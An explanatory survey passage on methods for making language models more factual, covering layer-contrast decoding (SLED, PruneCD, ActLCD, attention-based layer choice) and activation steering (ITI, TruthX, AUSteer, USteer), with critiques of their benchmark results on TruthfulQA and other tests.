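DoLa uses one early layer per word and chooses the word by the ratio between the layers' probabilities. *SLED* (2024), short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, changes both steps. Logits are a model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* describes SLED as using all of the model's layers instead of only the last.

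The method first contrasts the final scores with those of the early layers and combines the differences into an estimate of what the model knows, which the paper calls latent knowledge. This estimate is itself a set of probabilities for the candidate words. The decoder then moves the final scores one step toward it:

new scores = final scores − α × gradient of KL(latent, final)

The gradient gives the direction in which the KL divergence between the estimate and the model's prediction grows fastest, so the minus sign makes the two more alike. For this divergence the gradient has a simple form, and the step amounts to:

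new score(w) = final score(w) + α × [latent probability(w) − final probability(w)]

In the Washington example, the rescaled final probabilities of the two surviving words are 0.56 for "Seattle" and 0.44 for "Olympia". Suppose the latent estimate is 0.11 for "Seattle" and 0.89 for "Olympia". With α = 0.1, the scores move closer together, but "Seattle" still has the higher score. With α = 0.5, "Olympia" has a probability of just over 0.55, compared with 0.89 under DoLa.

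The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so a step can shift the gap between two words by at most 2α. A word that is far ahead therefore stays ahead, whatever the early layers predicted. DoLa has no such limit, so it needs the plausibility constraint to keep such a word in front. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), the two main settings a SLED user has to choose are the step size α and the number of top words to adjust.

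SLED keeps DoLa's central assumption that the change from early to late layers reveals the factual knowledge stored in a model. Unlike DoLa, it doesn't search for a single best layer, and it uses the contrast to correct the final prediction instead of replacing it.

SLED, the gentler correction, had mostly small effects on newer models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*. It raised GSM8K scores on all four, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. On TruthfulQA, the joint score changed by less than 1.5 points for three models but fell from 56.1 to 41.9 for GLM-4. Zhang, Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt SLED's code to these models, so their results may understate SLED's performance.

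*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses more information from the layers than DoLa does. It follows each word's score from the lower to the higher layers, fits a straight line to the scores with linear regression, and uses the result to adjust the final probabilities. The paper reports improvements of up to 4.9 percent on TruthfulQA, 8.1 percent on StrategyQA and 7.3 percent on GSM8K.

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, question DoLa's assumption that the final layer makes the most reliable prediction. They extrapolate the probabilities of critical words past the last layer, as if the network continued, and use the result as the expert. They also choose the lower layer by the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, so the choice no longer depends on the final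 layer.

### PruneCD: skipping layers instead of stopping early

DoLa's amateur layer must be worse than the expert but still informative. If the Washington example had a third candidate, a low layer whose readout gives each of 32,000 words the same probability, contrasting with it would divide every word's probability by the same number. The ratios for "Seattle" and "Olympia" would stay in the proportion 5 to 4, and "Seattle" would win with 56 percent. But DoLa's rule picks the layer that diverges most from the final prediction, and this readout's divergence is about 0.53, nearly four times that of layer 16. The rule would therefore choose this layer even though it doesn't help.

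*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee et al., 2025) found that this happens in practice. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the final predictions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 1.37, and the early readouts that DoLa uses as its amateur averaged 11.75. A perfectly even spread over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries has an entropy of 11.76, so the amateur's predictions were nearly uniform and could hardly point to a particular error. The top 25 words of the early readout and the final layer had on average 0.43 words in common.

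The divergence rule also consistently selected the lowest candidate layer, which was layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31 and layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15. Whether the word was a name or a full stop made little difference. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found a similar pattern in the original LLaMA-7B, where DoLa chose layer 16 for TruthfulQA in over 80 percent of cases. The choice still varies somewhat in that model, and Chuang and colleagues had found that the divergence for names was more often than not largest in layers 20 to 30. In the newer model, DoLa's choice of layer no longer seems to adapt to the word.

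PruneCD builds a better amateur by skipping a few middle layers and running the rest as usual. The running state passes unchanged from the layer before the gap to the layer after it. The last layers still sharpen the prediction, which an early readout misses. On the same TriviaQA questions, the pruned model had an entropy of 2.27 and shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 words with the full model.

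To find the layers to skip, Yu and colleagues first keep the half of the layers whose removal does the least harm to the model's fluency. They then remove these one at a time and measure the drop in MC1 on TruthfulQA validation questions. The layers that cause the largest drops form the set, usually three to eight of them in the 8B model. One of their examples skips layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. The amateur should therefore write nearly as fluently as the expert but know less. Its score enters with a weight λ:

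score(w) = log p_expert(w) − λ × log p_amateur(w)

Yu and colleagues used a λ of 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA. On the other question-answering tests they used 0.1 to 0.3, so the final prediction dominates in those tests. The table gives results in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Natural Questions consists of real search queries with short answers.

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
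| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| TruthfulQA, joint score | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |

PruneCD's largest gain, on TruthfulQA, is its least convincing. Most of the gain in the joint score comes from informativeness, which rose from 42 to 85 percent. But the model with PruneCD often wrote "I have no comment" and then briefly explained why it was uncertain, and the automatic judges counted such replies as both truthful and informative.

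Scores on the two tests of plain factual recall rose by about half a point, which on TriviaQA's 11,313 questions is about 55 more correct answers. The GSM8K score rose by over four points. If skipping layers exposed stored facts that ordinary decoding misses, the recall scores should have risen the most. The GSM8K result looks solid, since it held up at 81.4 when Yu and colleagues stopped tuning the settings for each task, but it may come from better reasoning rather than better recall.

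Like DoLa, PruneCD gets its amateur from the model itself and treats some layers as more important than others for facts. It drops DoLa's early-layer readout and its divergence rule for choosing a layer. The layers it selects in that example are in the first half of the network, which fits poorly with the claim that facts emerge in later layers.

### ActLCD: learning when to contrast

DoLa applies its contrast to every word. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that this makes a model "overthink" simple ones. In their example, a model solving a word problem should begin by restating what the question says. With DoLa, it attempts the arithmetic in its first sentence, and an early mistake affects everything after it because the model never goes back. The plausibility constraint protects a word only if the model is nearly certain of it, and a solution can usually begin in several acceptable ways.

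Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding (ActLCD) adds a small controller that decides at each word whether to contrast layers. If so, the decoder uses DoLa's log ratio. Otherwise it uses the final layer's prediction unchanged. The controller takes activations and scores from intermediate layers as input, and it is trained on example texts in which each word is labeled to show whether contrast is appropriate there.

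Training has two stages. The controller first learns to imitate the labels. It then learns to estimate the total reward that each decision will bring over the rest of the text, while ignoring decisions that the imitation stage considered improbable. The rewards for a single word are:

| | Contrast needed | Contrast not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller contrasts | +1 | −1 |
| Controller does not contrast | −5 | +2 |

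The large penalty for missing a needed contrast encourages the controller to contrast readily. If p is the probability that a word needs contrast, the average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for contrasting and 2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p for not contrasting. Ignoring effects on later words, contrasting therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is above one third.

On GSM8K, the selective method improved every model in the comparison, while contrast at every word lowered three of the four scores:

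| Model | Greedy decoding | DoLa | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 60.1 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.3 |

The pattern was the same on StrategyQA, where ActLCD gained 0.4 to 7.5 points. Long factual answers improved less. On 120 prompts from LongFact, the share of correct claims rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points. A combined score that also rewards the number of correct claims rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1 and 1.7 for Gemma, stayed level for Mistral and fell by 1.5 for GLM-4. With so few prompts, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

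ActLCD keeps nearly all of DoLa's method, including the early readouts and the ratio between late and early layers, but drops the assumption that the ratio helps, or at least does no harm, at every word. This fits DoLa's original observation quite well, since function words that settle in the middle layers have little to gain from contrast. Unlike DoLa, ActLCD requires labeled words and a trained controller, although the language model itself is unchanged.

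### Choosing the layer by attention

If the divergence between predictions is a poor guide to the right layer, another internal signal might do better. Sakai and colleagues use attention, the weights that decide how much each head copies from each earlier word. They average these weights over all the heads of a layer, which gives a distribution over the text so far, and test three rules:

- Attention-JSD picks the layer whose attention differs most from that of the final layer, by the same divergence that DoLa uses.
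- Attention-Entropy-Max picks the layer that spreads its attention most evenly over the earlier words.
- Attention-Entropy-Min picks the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest words, on the hypothesis that the model is then relying on specific evidence.

The rest of the method is the same as in DoLa, including the early readouts and the constraint. Sakai and colleagues still assume that subtracting an earlier layer brings out facts, but they reject the idea that the layer to subtract is the one whose output differs most.

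The benefit was clearest on the oldest models. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, Attention-Entropy-Min raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8 and MC3 from 30.5 to 36.5, while MC1 fell from 34.6 to 33.4. It chose layers from 22 to 30, whereas DoLa mostly chose layer 16. For Mistral-7B, DoLa and all three attention rules scored within 0.2 points of one another on every measure, and for Gemma-7B they scored within about half a point.

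On FACTOR, the attention rules roughly matched DoLa, but Sakai and colleagues did not reproduce DoLa's small gain for LLaMA-65B on Wikipedia passages. The unmodified model scored 72.1 percent, DoLa 70.4 and the attention rules between 70.8 and 71.1. They ran that model at reduced numerical precision to fit it into memory, which may partly explain the different result.

The gain on LLaMA-7B may not come from attention. Chuang and colleagues reached an MC3 of 40.0 on that model by using layer 30 for every word, higher than the 36.5 from Attention-Entropy-Min. The two papers' scores for the same method differ by a few points, so the comparison is loose. Even so, it suggests that moving the contrast to a layer near the end helps on TruthfulQA, and that the attention rule is a more complicated way to do this.

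Sakai and colleagues also tried using a single head to choose the layer. With head 6, LLaMA-7B had an MC3 of 38.4, and head 6 ranked first in three of five random subsets of 100 questions. All the subsets come from the same 817 questions, however, so the result doesn't show that head 6 would be a good choice on another test.

The model also got different questions right under different rules. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa and Attention-Entropy-Max both ranked the best answer first on 150 questions, DoLa alone on 111, and Attention-Entropy-Max alone on 87. Fewer than half of the questions that at least one rule got right were therefore right under both, whereas a reliable signal of factual knowledge should lead to largely the same answers whichever sensible layer is used for the contrast.

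## Shifting internal activations toward truthful answers

Layer contrast uses the way a model's predictions change from layer to layer to find facts. Activation steering instead relies on the observation that a model's activations often separate true answers from false ones even when the model writes the false one. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found that their probe of LLaMA-7B's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. They also cite earlier work in which models judged their own answers with high accuracy. If the activations carry the right information but the answer is false, the later steps must be failing to use that information. Moving the activations further toward the "true" side should then make the later steps more likely to use it.

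The gap alone doesn't establish this, because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one. The better test is to shift the activations and see whether the answers change.

### How ITI chooses what to shift

LLaMA-7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and each of these 1,024 heads produces a list of 128 numbers at every word. ITI changes the output of a few dozen heads. The procedure runs as follows:

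1. The researchers turn TruthfulQA's reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each with a label of true or false.
2. The model reads each pair, and the researchers record the output of every head at the last word of the answer.
3. They train a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. They rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the top K.
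5. For each of these heads, they compute a truthful direction θ, with a length of 1, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along that direction.
6. While the model writes an answer, they add the same shift to each chosen head at every new word.

The probe is a linear classifier that multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing. The best, on head 18 of layer 14, classified 83.3 percent of the validation answers correctly. A single probe that read all 1,024 heads reached 84.4 percent, so a linear probe could read nearly as much about truth from the best head as from all of them together. Even in that head, the activations for true and false answers overlapped heavily. A second probe, restricted to directions at right angles to the first,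 still beat chance, which suggests that one direction does not capture everything the head encodes about truth.

The shift itself is simple:

new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

α sets the strength of the shift. Suppose a head produced two numbers instead of 128, with an average output of (0.5, 0.5) for true answers and (0.2, 0.1) for false ones. The difference is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 0.4 and α is 15, the shift has length ασ = 6 and adds (3.6, 4.8). An output of (0.1, 0.2) becomes (3.7, 5.0). Along θ, the average false answer is at 0.2 and the average true answer is at 0.7, so the shift moves this output from 0.22 to 6.22, far past both averages.

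Those proportions are realistic, because Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15. ITI adds the same large shift to only about 5 percent of the heads. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes those heads well outside their normal range, so it doesn't turn a typical false activation into a typical true one. Li and colleagues have no theory for the best values and found them by trial. The joint score rose with strength up to a point and then fell, partly because a strongly steered model more often declines to comment. Because the shift is constant, a developer can build it into the model's parameters in advance.

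With each variant at its best strength, shifting only the few selected heads gave LLaMA-7B a joint score of 42.3, compared with 35.4 for shifting every head. Li and colleagues also tried shifting the same number of individual activation values, chosen from anywhere in the network by their weights in the single large probe. That variant had the highest share of truthful answers, 55.3 percent, but its joint score was only 39.2, and it disturbed the model's ordinary predictions much more.

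### ITI's scores in 2023

The table gives percentages without and with ITI. In these tests, Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find the directions and the other half to score the answers, then swapped the halves.

| Model | Joint score | Truthful answers | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
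| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

The paper's abstract describes Alpaca's rise from 32.5 to 65.1 percent as a gain in truthfulness, but those figures are joint scores for truthfulness and informativeness. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, because nearly all of its answers were informative with or without steering. But steering reduced Vicuna's share of informative answers from about 93 to 84 percent (the joint score divided by the truthful rate), so some of its gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers.

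MC1 rose by only three to six points, so steering changed what the models wrote much more than it changed which reference answer they gave the highest probability. This may be because a written answer can depend on a single early word, and steering that changes that word also changes the rest of the answer.

A simpler method, putting labelled questions and answers into the prompt, also raised LLaMA-7B's joint score more than ITI did. Li and colleagues limited every method to labelled answers from 5 percent of the questions, about 40 of them. ITI reached a joint score of 43.5, prompting reached 49.5, and the two combined reached 51.4. Fine-tuning on the same data reached 36.1. Adding ITI to the prompt left MC1 unchanged at 32.5.

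### Why the difference of means beats the probe's own direction

A probe's weights give one direction for shifting activations. Another, which Li and colleagues call the mass mean shift, is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. They compared these two with a random direction and with one from contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that looks for a direction separating paired statements with opposite truth values. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately.

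| Direction | Joint score of LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| CCS | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 |

The random direction hardly helped, so the gain does not come from merely disturbing the model. CCS achieved about a quarter of the gain. It fits its direction without truth labels but does not identify which end is the true one, so Li and colleagues used labels to decide. They also used labels to build its pairs, each with one true and one false answer to the same question.

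The poor performance of the probe weights is more surprising, since the probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) offers an explanation. Suppose that truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature, such as formal wording, moves it along (1, 1). A classifier that used the direction (1, 0) would sometimes mistake formal statements for true ones, because the two directions overlap. A good classifier uses (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the formality direction, so formality doesn't affect its output. But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of truth and removes one unit of formality, because (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1). The difference between the mean activations of true and false statements doesn't have this problem if formality is equally common in both groups, since its effect cancels in the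 subtraction and leaves a shift along (1, 0).

### Directions that a probe can read and the model may ignore

A probe will use any pattern that separates its training examples. If TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be more hedged than its false ones, a probe could learn to detect hedging, and steering would produce cautious sentences instead of correct ones. Marks and Tegmark note that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". The activations might also encode truth without any later layer using it, in which case a probe would score well but shifting activations along its direction would not change the output.

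Only intervention can address that second risk, and Huang lists the controls that make an intervention convincing: statements with reversed truth labels, paraphrases that keep the fact, and random shifts of equal size. ITI's shift does change the model's answers, and the study includes a random-direction control. However, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA questions both to find the directions and to measure the main gains, so a quirk of the benchmark's wording could contribute to both.

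Marks and Tegmark designed a stricter test with short statements whose truth is not in dispute, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They derived directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The model saw a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE and had to mark a new one. Before it answered, they added the direction to its activations at the end of the new statement. They scaled the shift to equal the distance between an average false statement and an average true one, as measured by the probe, which made it far gentler than ITI's. An effect of 0 means the shift did not change the model's verdict. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it called true ones true, or the reverse.

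| Direction, from city statements | LLaMA-2-13B: false to true | true to false | LLaMA-2-70B: false to true | true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

Probe weights and the difference of means classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 13B model, however, the difference of means changed the verdict, while the probe weights hardly did. The objection therefore holds for probe weights in that model but not for the difference of means, which worked on a topic it was not fitted to. In the 70B model, the two directions were about equally effective.

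These results give only limited support for steering toward truthfulness, for two reasons. First, Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text unrelated to truth, by separating probable from improbable last words. In the 13B model its effects were 0.70 and 0.54, not far below those of the city direction. The true Spanish statements are also more probable as text than the false ones, so plausibility may account for part of the effect. It can't account for all of it, because probes for plausibility did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability diverge, such as "The city of Paris is not in" followed by a country. Second, undisputed statements can't distinguish a direction for truth from one for common belief. TruthfulQA consists of questions where the two differ, so steering toward common belief would push a model toward false answers there.

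### More word positions, better probes and a learned truth space

Later researchers kept ITI's outline and changed its parts. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. They also stopped relying on the last word of each answer alone. They trained the probes on activations averaged over the last four words, or word pieces, and computed the shift from the last six. The results are for Llama-2-7B with example questions in the prompt:

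| Method | MC1 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 33.5 |
| ITI | 36.4 |
| Non-linear probe only | 40.8 |
| Several word positions only | 43.0 |
| Both changes | 50.2 |

The non-linear probe only changes which heads the researchers select, and the shift is still a fixed vector for each head. Its contribution therefore suggests that ITI's linear probes missed useful heads. The non-linear probes improved on the linear ones most in the first six layers. Larger probe networks did worse, probably because TruthfulQA's roughly 800 questions are too few to train them. Averaging over several positions helped at least as much as the non-linear probe, which suggests that information about an answer's truth is spread across the activations for its last few words.

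Hoscilowicz and colleagues report a relative gain over ITI of "over 16 %", but the scores in their table differ by 13.8 points, or 38 percent. They also chose the numbers of positions, four and six, by comparing MC1 scores on TruthfulQA, the same test on which they report the gain, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Truth Forest*, observed that truth takes up more than one direction, so they trained several probes for each head, with directions forced to be at right angles to one another. They also collected activations from a wider range of positions. They report that Llama-2-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 40.8 to 74.5 percent. In the comparison by Hoscilowicz and colleagues, the method's MC1 was 39.3, about three points above ITI's, so here too the model's written answers seem to improve far more than its ranking of fixed answers.

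*TruthX* (2024) looks for the direction in a space it learns by training an auto-encoder, a network that maps its input to a new representation from which it can recover the original. The auto-encoder maps each activation into two separate spaces, one for meaning and one for truthfulness. TruthX edits only the second, which is meant to change whether an answer is true without changing its content. It also edits more of the network than ITI does, changing the output of the feed-forward parts as well as the attention. The best settings for Llama-2-7B's multiple-choice answers were ten edited layers and a strength of 4.5, according to *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024).

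According to its project page, *TruthX* improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20 percent across 13 models. The same vector can also push a model toward hallucinated answers, which suggests that the edit controls something related to truth and doesn't simply make the model cautious. Other researchers report less favourable results. *REAL* (2025), a paper on choosing which parts of a model to steer, lists Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 score as 28.5 without steering and 31.5 with TruthX.

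### Fitting the shift to the answer in progress

ITI steers with the same strength whether the model is about to give a correct answer or a false one. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this can turn right answers into wrong ones. Its method uses the probes to monitor the model's activations as it writes, and steers only when they don't look truthful, with a strength that depends on the probe results. When it steers, it first goes back to an earlier point in the text, so it can also undo a false name that the model has already written.

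The paper also explains why its method waits for the answer to begin. Some adaptive methods use only the question to decide how to steer. This works for harmful requests, which can be recognized from the question, but a question about history doesn't show whether the answer will be false, and those methods scored poorly on TruthfulQA. The benefit of adapting the steering strength is harder to judge. Without it, the method still reached a joint score of 82.1, so it can have added at most 18 points, and the rest of the gain must come from other parts of the design.

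Other methods adapt the direction as well as the strength. *TruthFlow* trains a generative model to produce a separate correction vector for each question, meant to move the activation from a hallucinated state to a truthful one. *IDEEA* (2026) avoids that training by matching the current activation to clusters of stored ones and taking the direction from the match. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats each layer as approximately linear and calculates the shift with methods from control engineering. It reports that the joint score of Llama-3-8B rose by about 17 percent while more than 96 percent of the answers stayed informative.

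### Editing single numbers instead of whole heads

ITI moves all 128 numbers of a chosen head together. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that this mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. When a layer multiplies an activation by a weight matrix, each number in the activation scales one column of the matrix, and the output is the sum of the scaled columns:

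output = x₁ × column 1 + x₂ × column 2 + …

Each number therefore controls its own contribution, and different contributions favour different next words. Feng and colleagues tested this on a single head of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The model answered 70.5 percent correctly without steering and 71.6 percent with ITI's shift on that head. Steering only the 84th of the head's 128 numbers gave 74.5 percent, while steering some of the others lowered the score. They tested one number in four, so the 84th was the best of about 32 attempts and part of its lead may be luck. The wide spread between helpful and harmful numbers is a more reliable finding.

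AUSteer uses pairs of good and bad answers to the same question and counts how often each activation value is higher for the good answer. A value that is higher in 80 of 100 pairs scores 0.8. One that is lower in 80 of 100 pairs gets the same score but has the opposite effect. The method ranks all the values in the model by score and edits at most 100 of them, whereas the 48 heads that ITI edits contain 6,144. Activations and their raw differences tend to grow with depth, so counting makes layers comparable.

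The edit multiplies an activation instead of adding a constant to it, so the size of the change depends on the input. If good answers had higher values, a score of 0.8 and an overall strength of 0.5 multiply the activation by 1.4, which raises 2 to 2.8 but lowers −2 to −2.8. If good answers had lower values, the same settings multiply it by 0.6, which lowers 2 to 1.2 but raises −2 to −1.2. The edit therefore moves an activation toward the good answers only if the activation is positive.

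Feng and colleagues tested AUSteer on three sets of commonsense questions and two of arithmetic problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No steering | ITI | AUSteer, attention heads | AUSteer, feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

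On Gemma, choosing the numbers at random lowered the average to 79.1, so nearly all of the gain depends on which numbers the method edits. Replacing the multiplication with a fixed shift lowered the score by 1.9 points.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that picking individual numbers did worse than picking whole heads. The selection method may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues chose thousands of numbers by probe weights, which Marks and Tegmark's argument gives a reason to distrust. The tests also differ. Feng and colleagues' tests don't cover misconceptions, and their examples mark answers as good or bad for a particular task. They therefore steer toward correct answers on that kind of task, which may or may not be the same as steering toward truth in general.

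### Steering by the model's own confidence

All the methods so far use labelled examples to find a direction. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduce USteer, which needs no labelled examples and uses the model's confidence to compute a new direction at every word. They argue that a fixed direction suits a chain of reasoning badly because the activations mean different things from step to step.

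The final output step of a language model holds one list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and a word's score is high when its list points the same way as the activation. USteer takes an early readout at a layer near the end, finds the top word there and measures how closely the activation is aligned with that word:

confidence = (word's list · activation)² / (length of the activation)²

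It then moves the activation a short step in the direction that raises this number fastest. Suppose there are two words, A with the list (1, 0) and B with (0, 1), and the activation is (4, 3). Word A leads by 4 to 3, and the confidence is 16/25 = 0.64. A step of length 0.5 moves the activation to (4.3, 2.6). Now A leads by 4.3 to 2.6, and the confidence is 0.73. (The real calculation also has to pass through the model's last normalization step.)

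USteer always strengthens the word that the layer already favours, so it can correct a mistake mainly when that word is right and later steps would have lost it. DoLa instead subtracts an intermediate prediction, though usually one from a lower layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that USteer can reinforce an error the model is confident about. This is a serious limitation for questions like those in TruthfulQA, where the model may be confident in a popular misconception. They did not test USteer on that benchmark.

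They used two sets of commonsense questions and two of mathematical problems, 3,023 questions in all. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they also sorted the answers by how confident the unsteered model was. The table shows the net gain in percentage points over ordinary greedy decoding:

| Answers | USteer | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.3 |
| Least confident 25% | +6.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
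| Least confident 5% | +14.4 | +9.8 | +9.8 |

The last row covers about 150 questions, so USteer's lead over ITI there is seven answers. ITI and TruthX, which ignore confidence, also had their largest gains in that row. Some of the pattern must arise because answers the model barely preferred are easy to change and often wrong to begin with.

The confidence explanation also fits some of the tests poorly. Liu and colleagues measured how often a correct answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which would be 50 percent by chance. For the 1B model, the figure was 65 to 75 percent on GSM8K, depending on the layer, but only 51 to 52 percent on StrategyQA. Yet the model gained most on StrategyQA, from 58.5 to 63.3 percent. That is 11 more correct answers out of 229 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about six points. Either USteer helps there for some other reason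 or the gain is partly chance.

USteer finds its steering direction without labels, but Liu and colleagues still tuned the steering strength on validation questions for each test. The best strength for the 1B model ranged from 0.03 to 0.3. Qwen-3-32B, the largest model they tried, was already 77 to 95 percent accurate without steering, and steering produced 12 more correct answers out of 3,023.

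## The case that neither method helps newer models much

Sceptics expect newer models in general to gain as little from either method as Qwen-3-32B did from USteer. They argue that scoring choices inflated some of the 2023 results, and that instruction tuning has already removed many of the errors that DoLa and ITI target. Most of their evidence comes from three studies from 2025 and 2026, which all test layer contrast, though only one tests ITI.

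### DoLa on ten base models

Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten base models from seven families, with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers, then six thresholds for the plausibility constraint, and reported the setting with the highest MC1. They chose that setting using the same questions they report results on, which slightly favours DoLa.

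They also found a flaw in how Chuang and colleagues had scored TruthfulQA. Ordinary scoring adds up log probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's log ratios without the softmax. These ratios are positive whenever the final layer gives a word a higher probability than the early layer does, so an extra word usually raises the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true answer has eight words, each with a log ratio of 0.5, and a false answer has four words, each with a log ratio of 0.8. The totals are 4.0 and 3.2, so the true answer scores higher even though each of its words scores lower. The softmax subtracts the logarithm of the summed ratios of all candidate words from each word's score. If that amount is 2 at every position, the totals become 8 × (0.5 − 2) = −12 and 4 × (0.8 − 2) = −4.8, and the false answer scores higher.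 Summing the ratios without the softmax favors longer answers, while ordinary scoring favors shorter ones. The true answer is the longest one on some TruthfulQA questions, and a method that favors length will get those right even if it uses no factual knowledge.

To show how far length alone could go, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues dropped the early layer altogether. They took the model's plain final scores, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. The table gives MC2 in percent:

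| Model | Unmodified | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Constant added, no early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

A constant contains no information about any fact, yet it matches or beats uncorrected DoLa on the newer models. With the softmax restored, LLaMA-7B's MC2 rises from 41 to 52 percent, rather than to the 64 percent Chuang and colleagues reported. The correction hardly affects that model's MC1, which still rises from 26 to 32 percent.

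The corrected results for all ten models, in percent, without and with DoLa:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
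| Llama-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Apart from LLaMA-7B, only Pythia improves on TruthfulQA with DoLa, and it loses three points on FACTOR. Of the ten models, Qwen2-72B scores highest on TruthfulQA without DoLa and loses the most with it.

The rows that do not change at all are probably explained by nearly uniform early readouts, which Yu and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Dividing by a uniform prediction changes nothing after the softmax. Without the softmax, it adds the same constant to every word's log probability, about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000, so on such models the uncorrected DoLa would be almost the same procedure as the constant test. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues give a related reason, that in most of these models the right and wrong answers become probable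 at the same layer.

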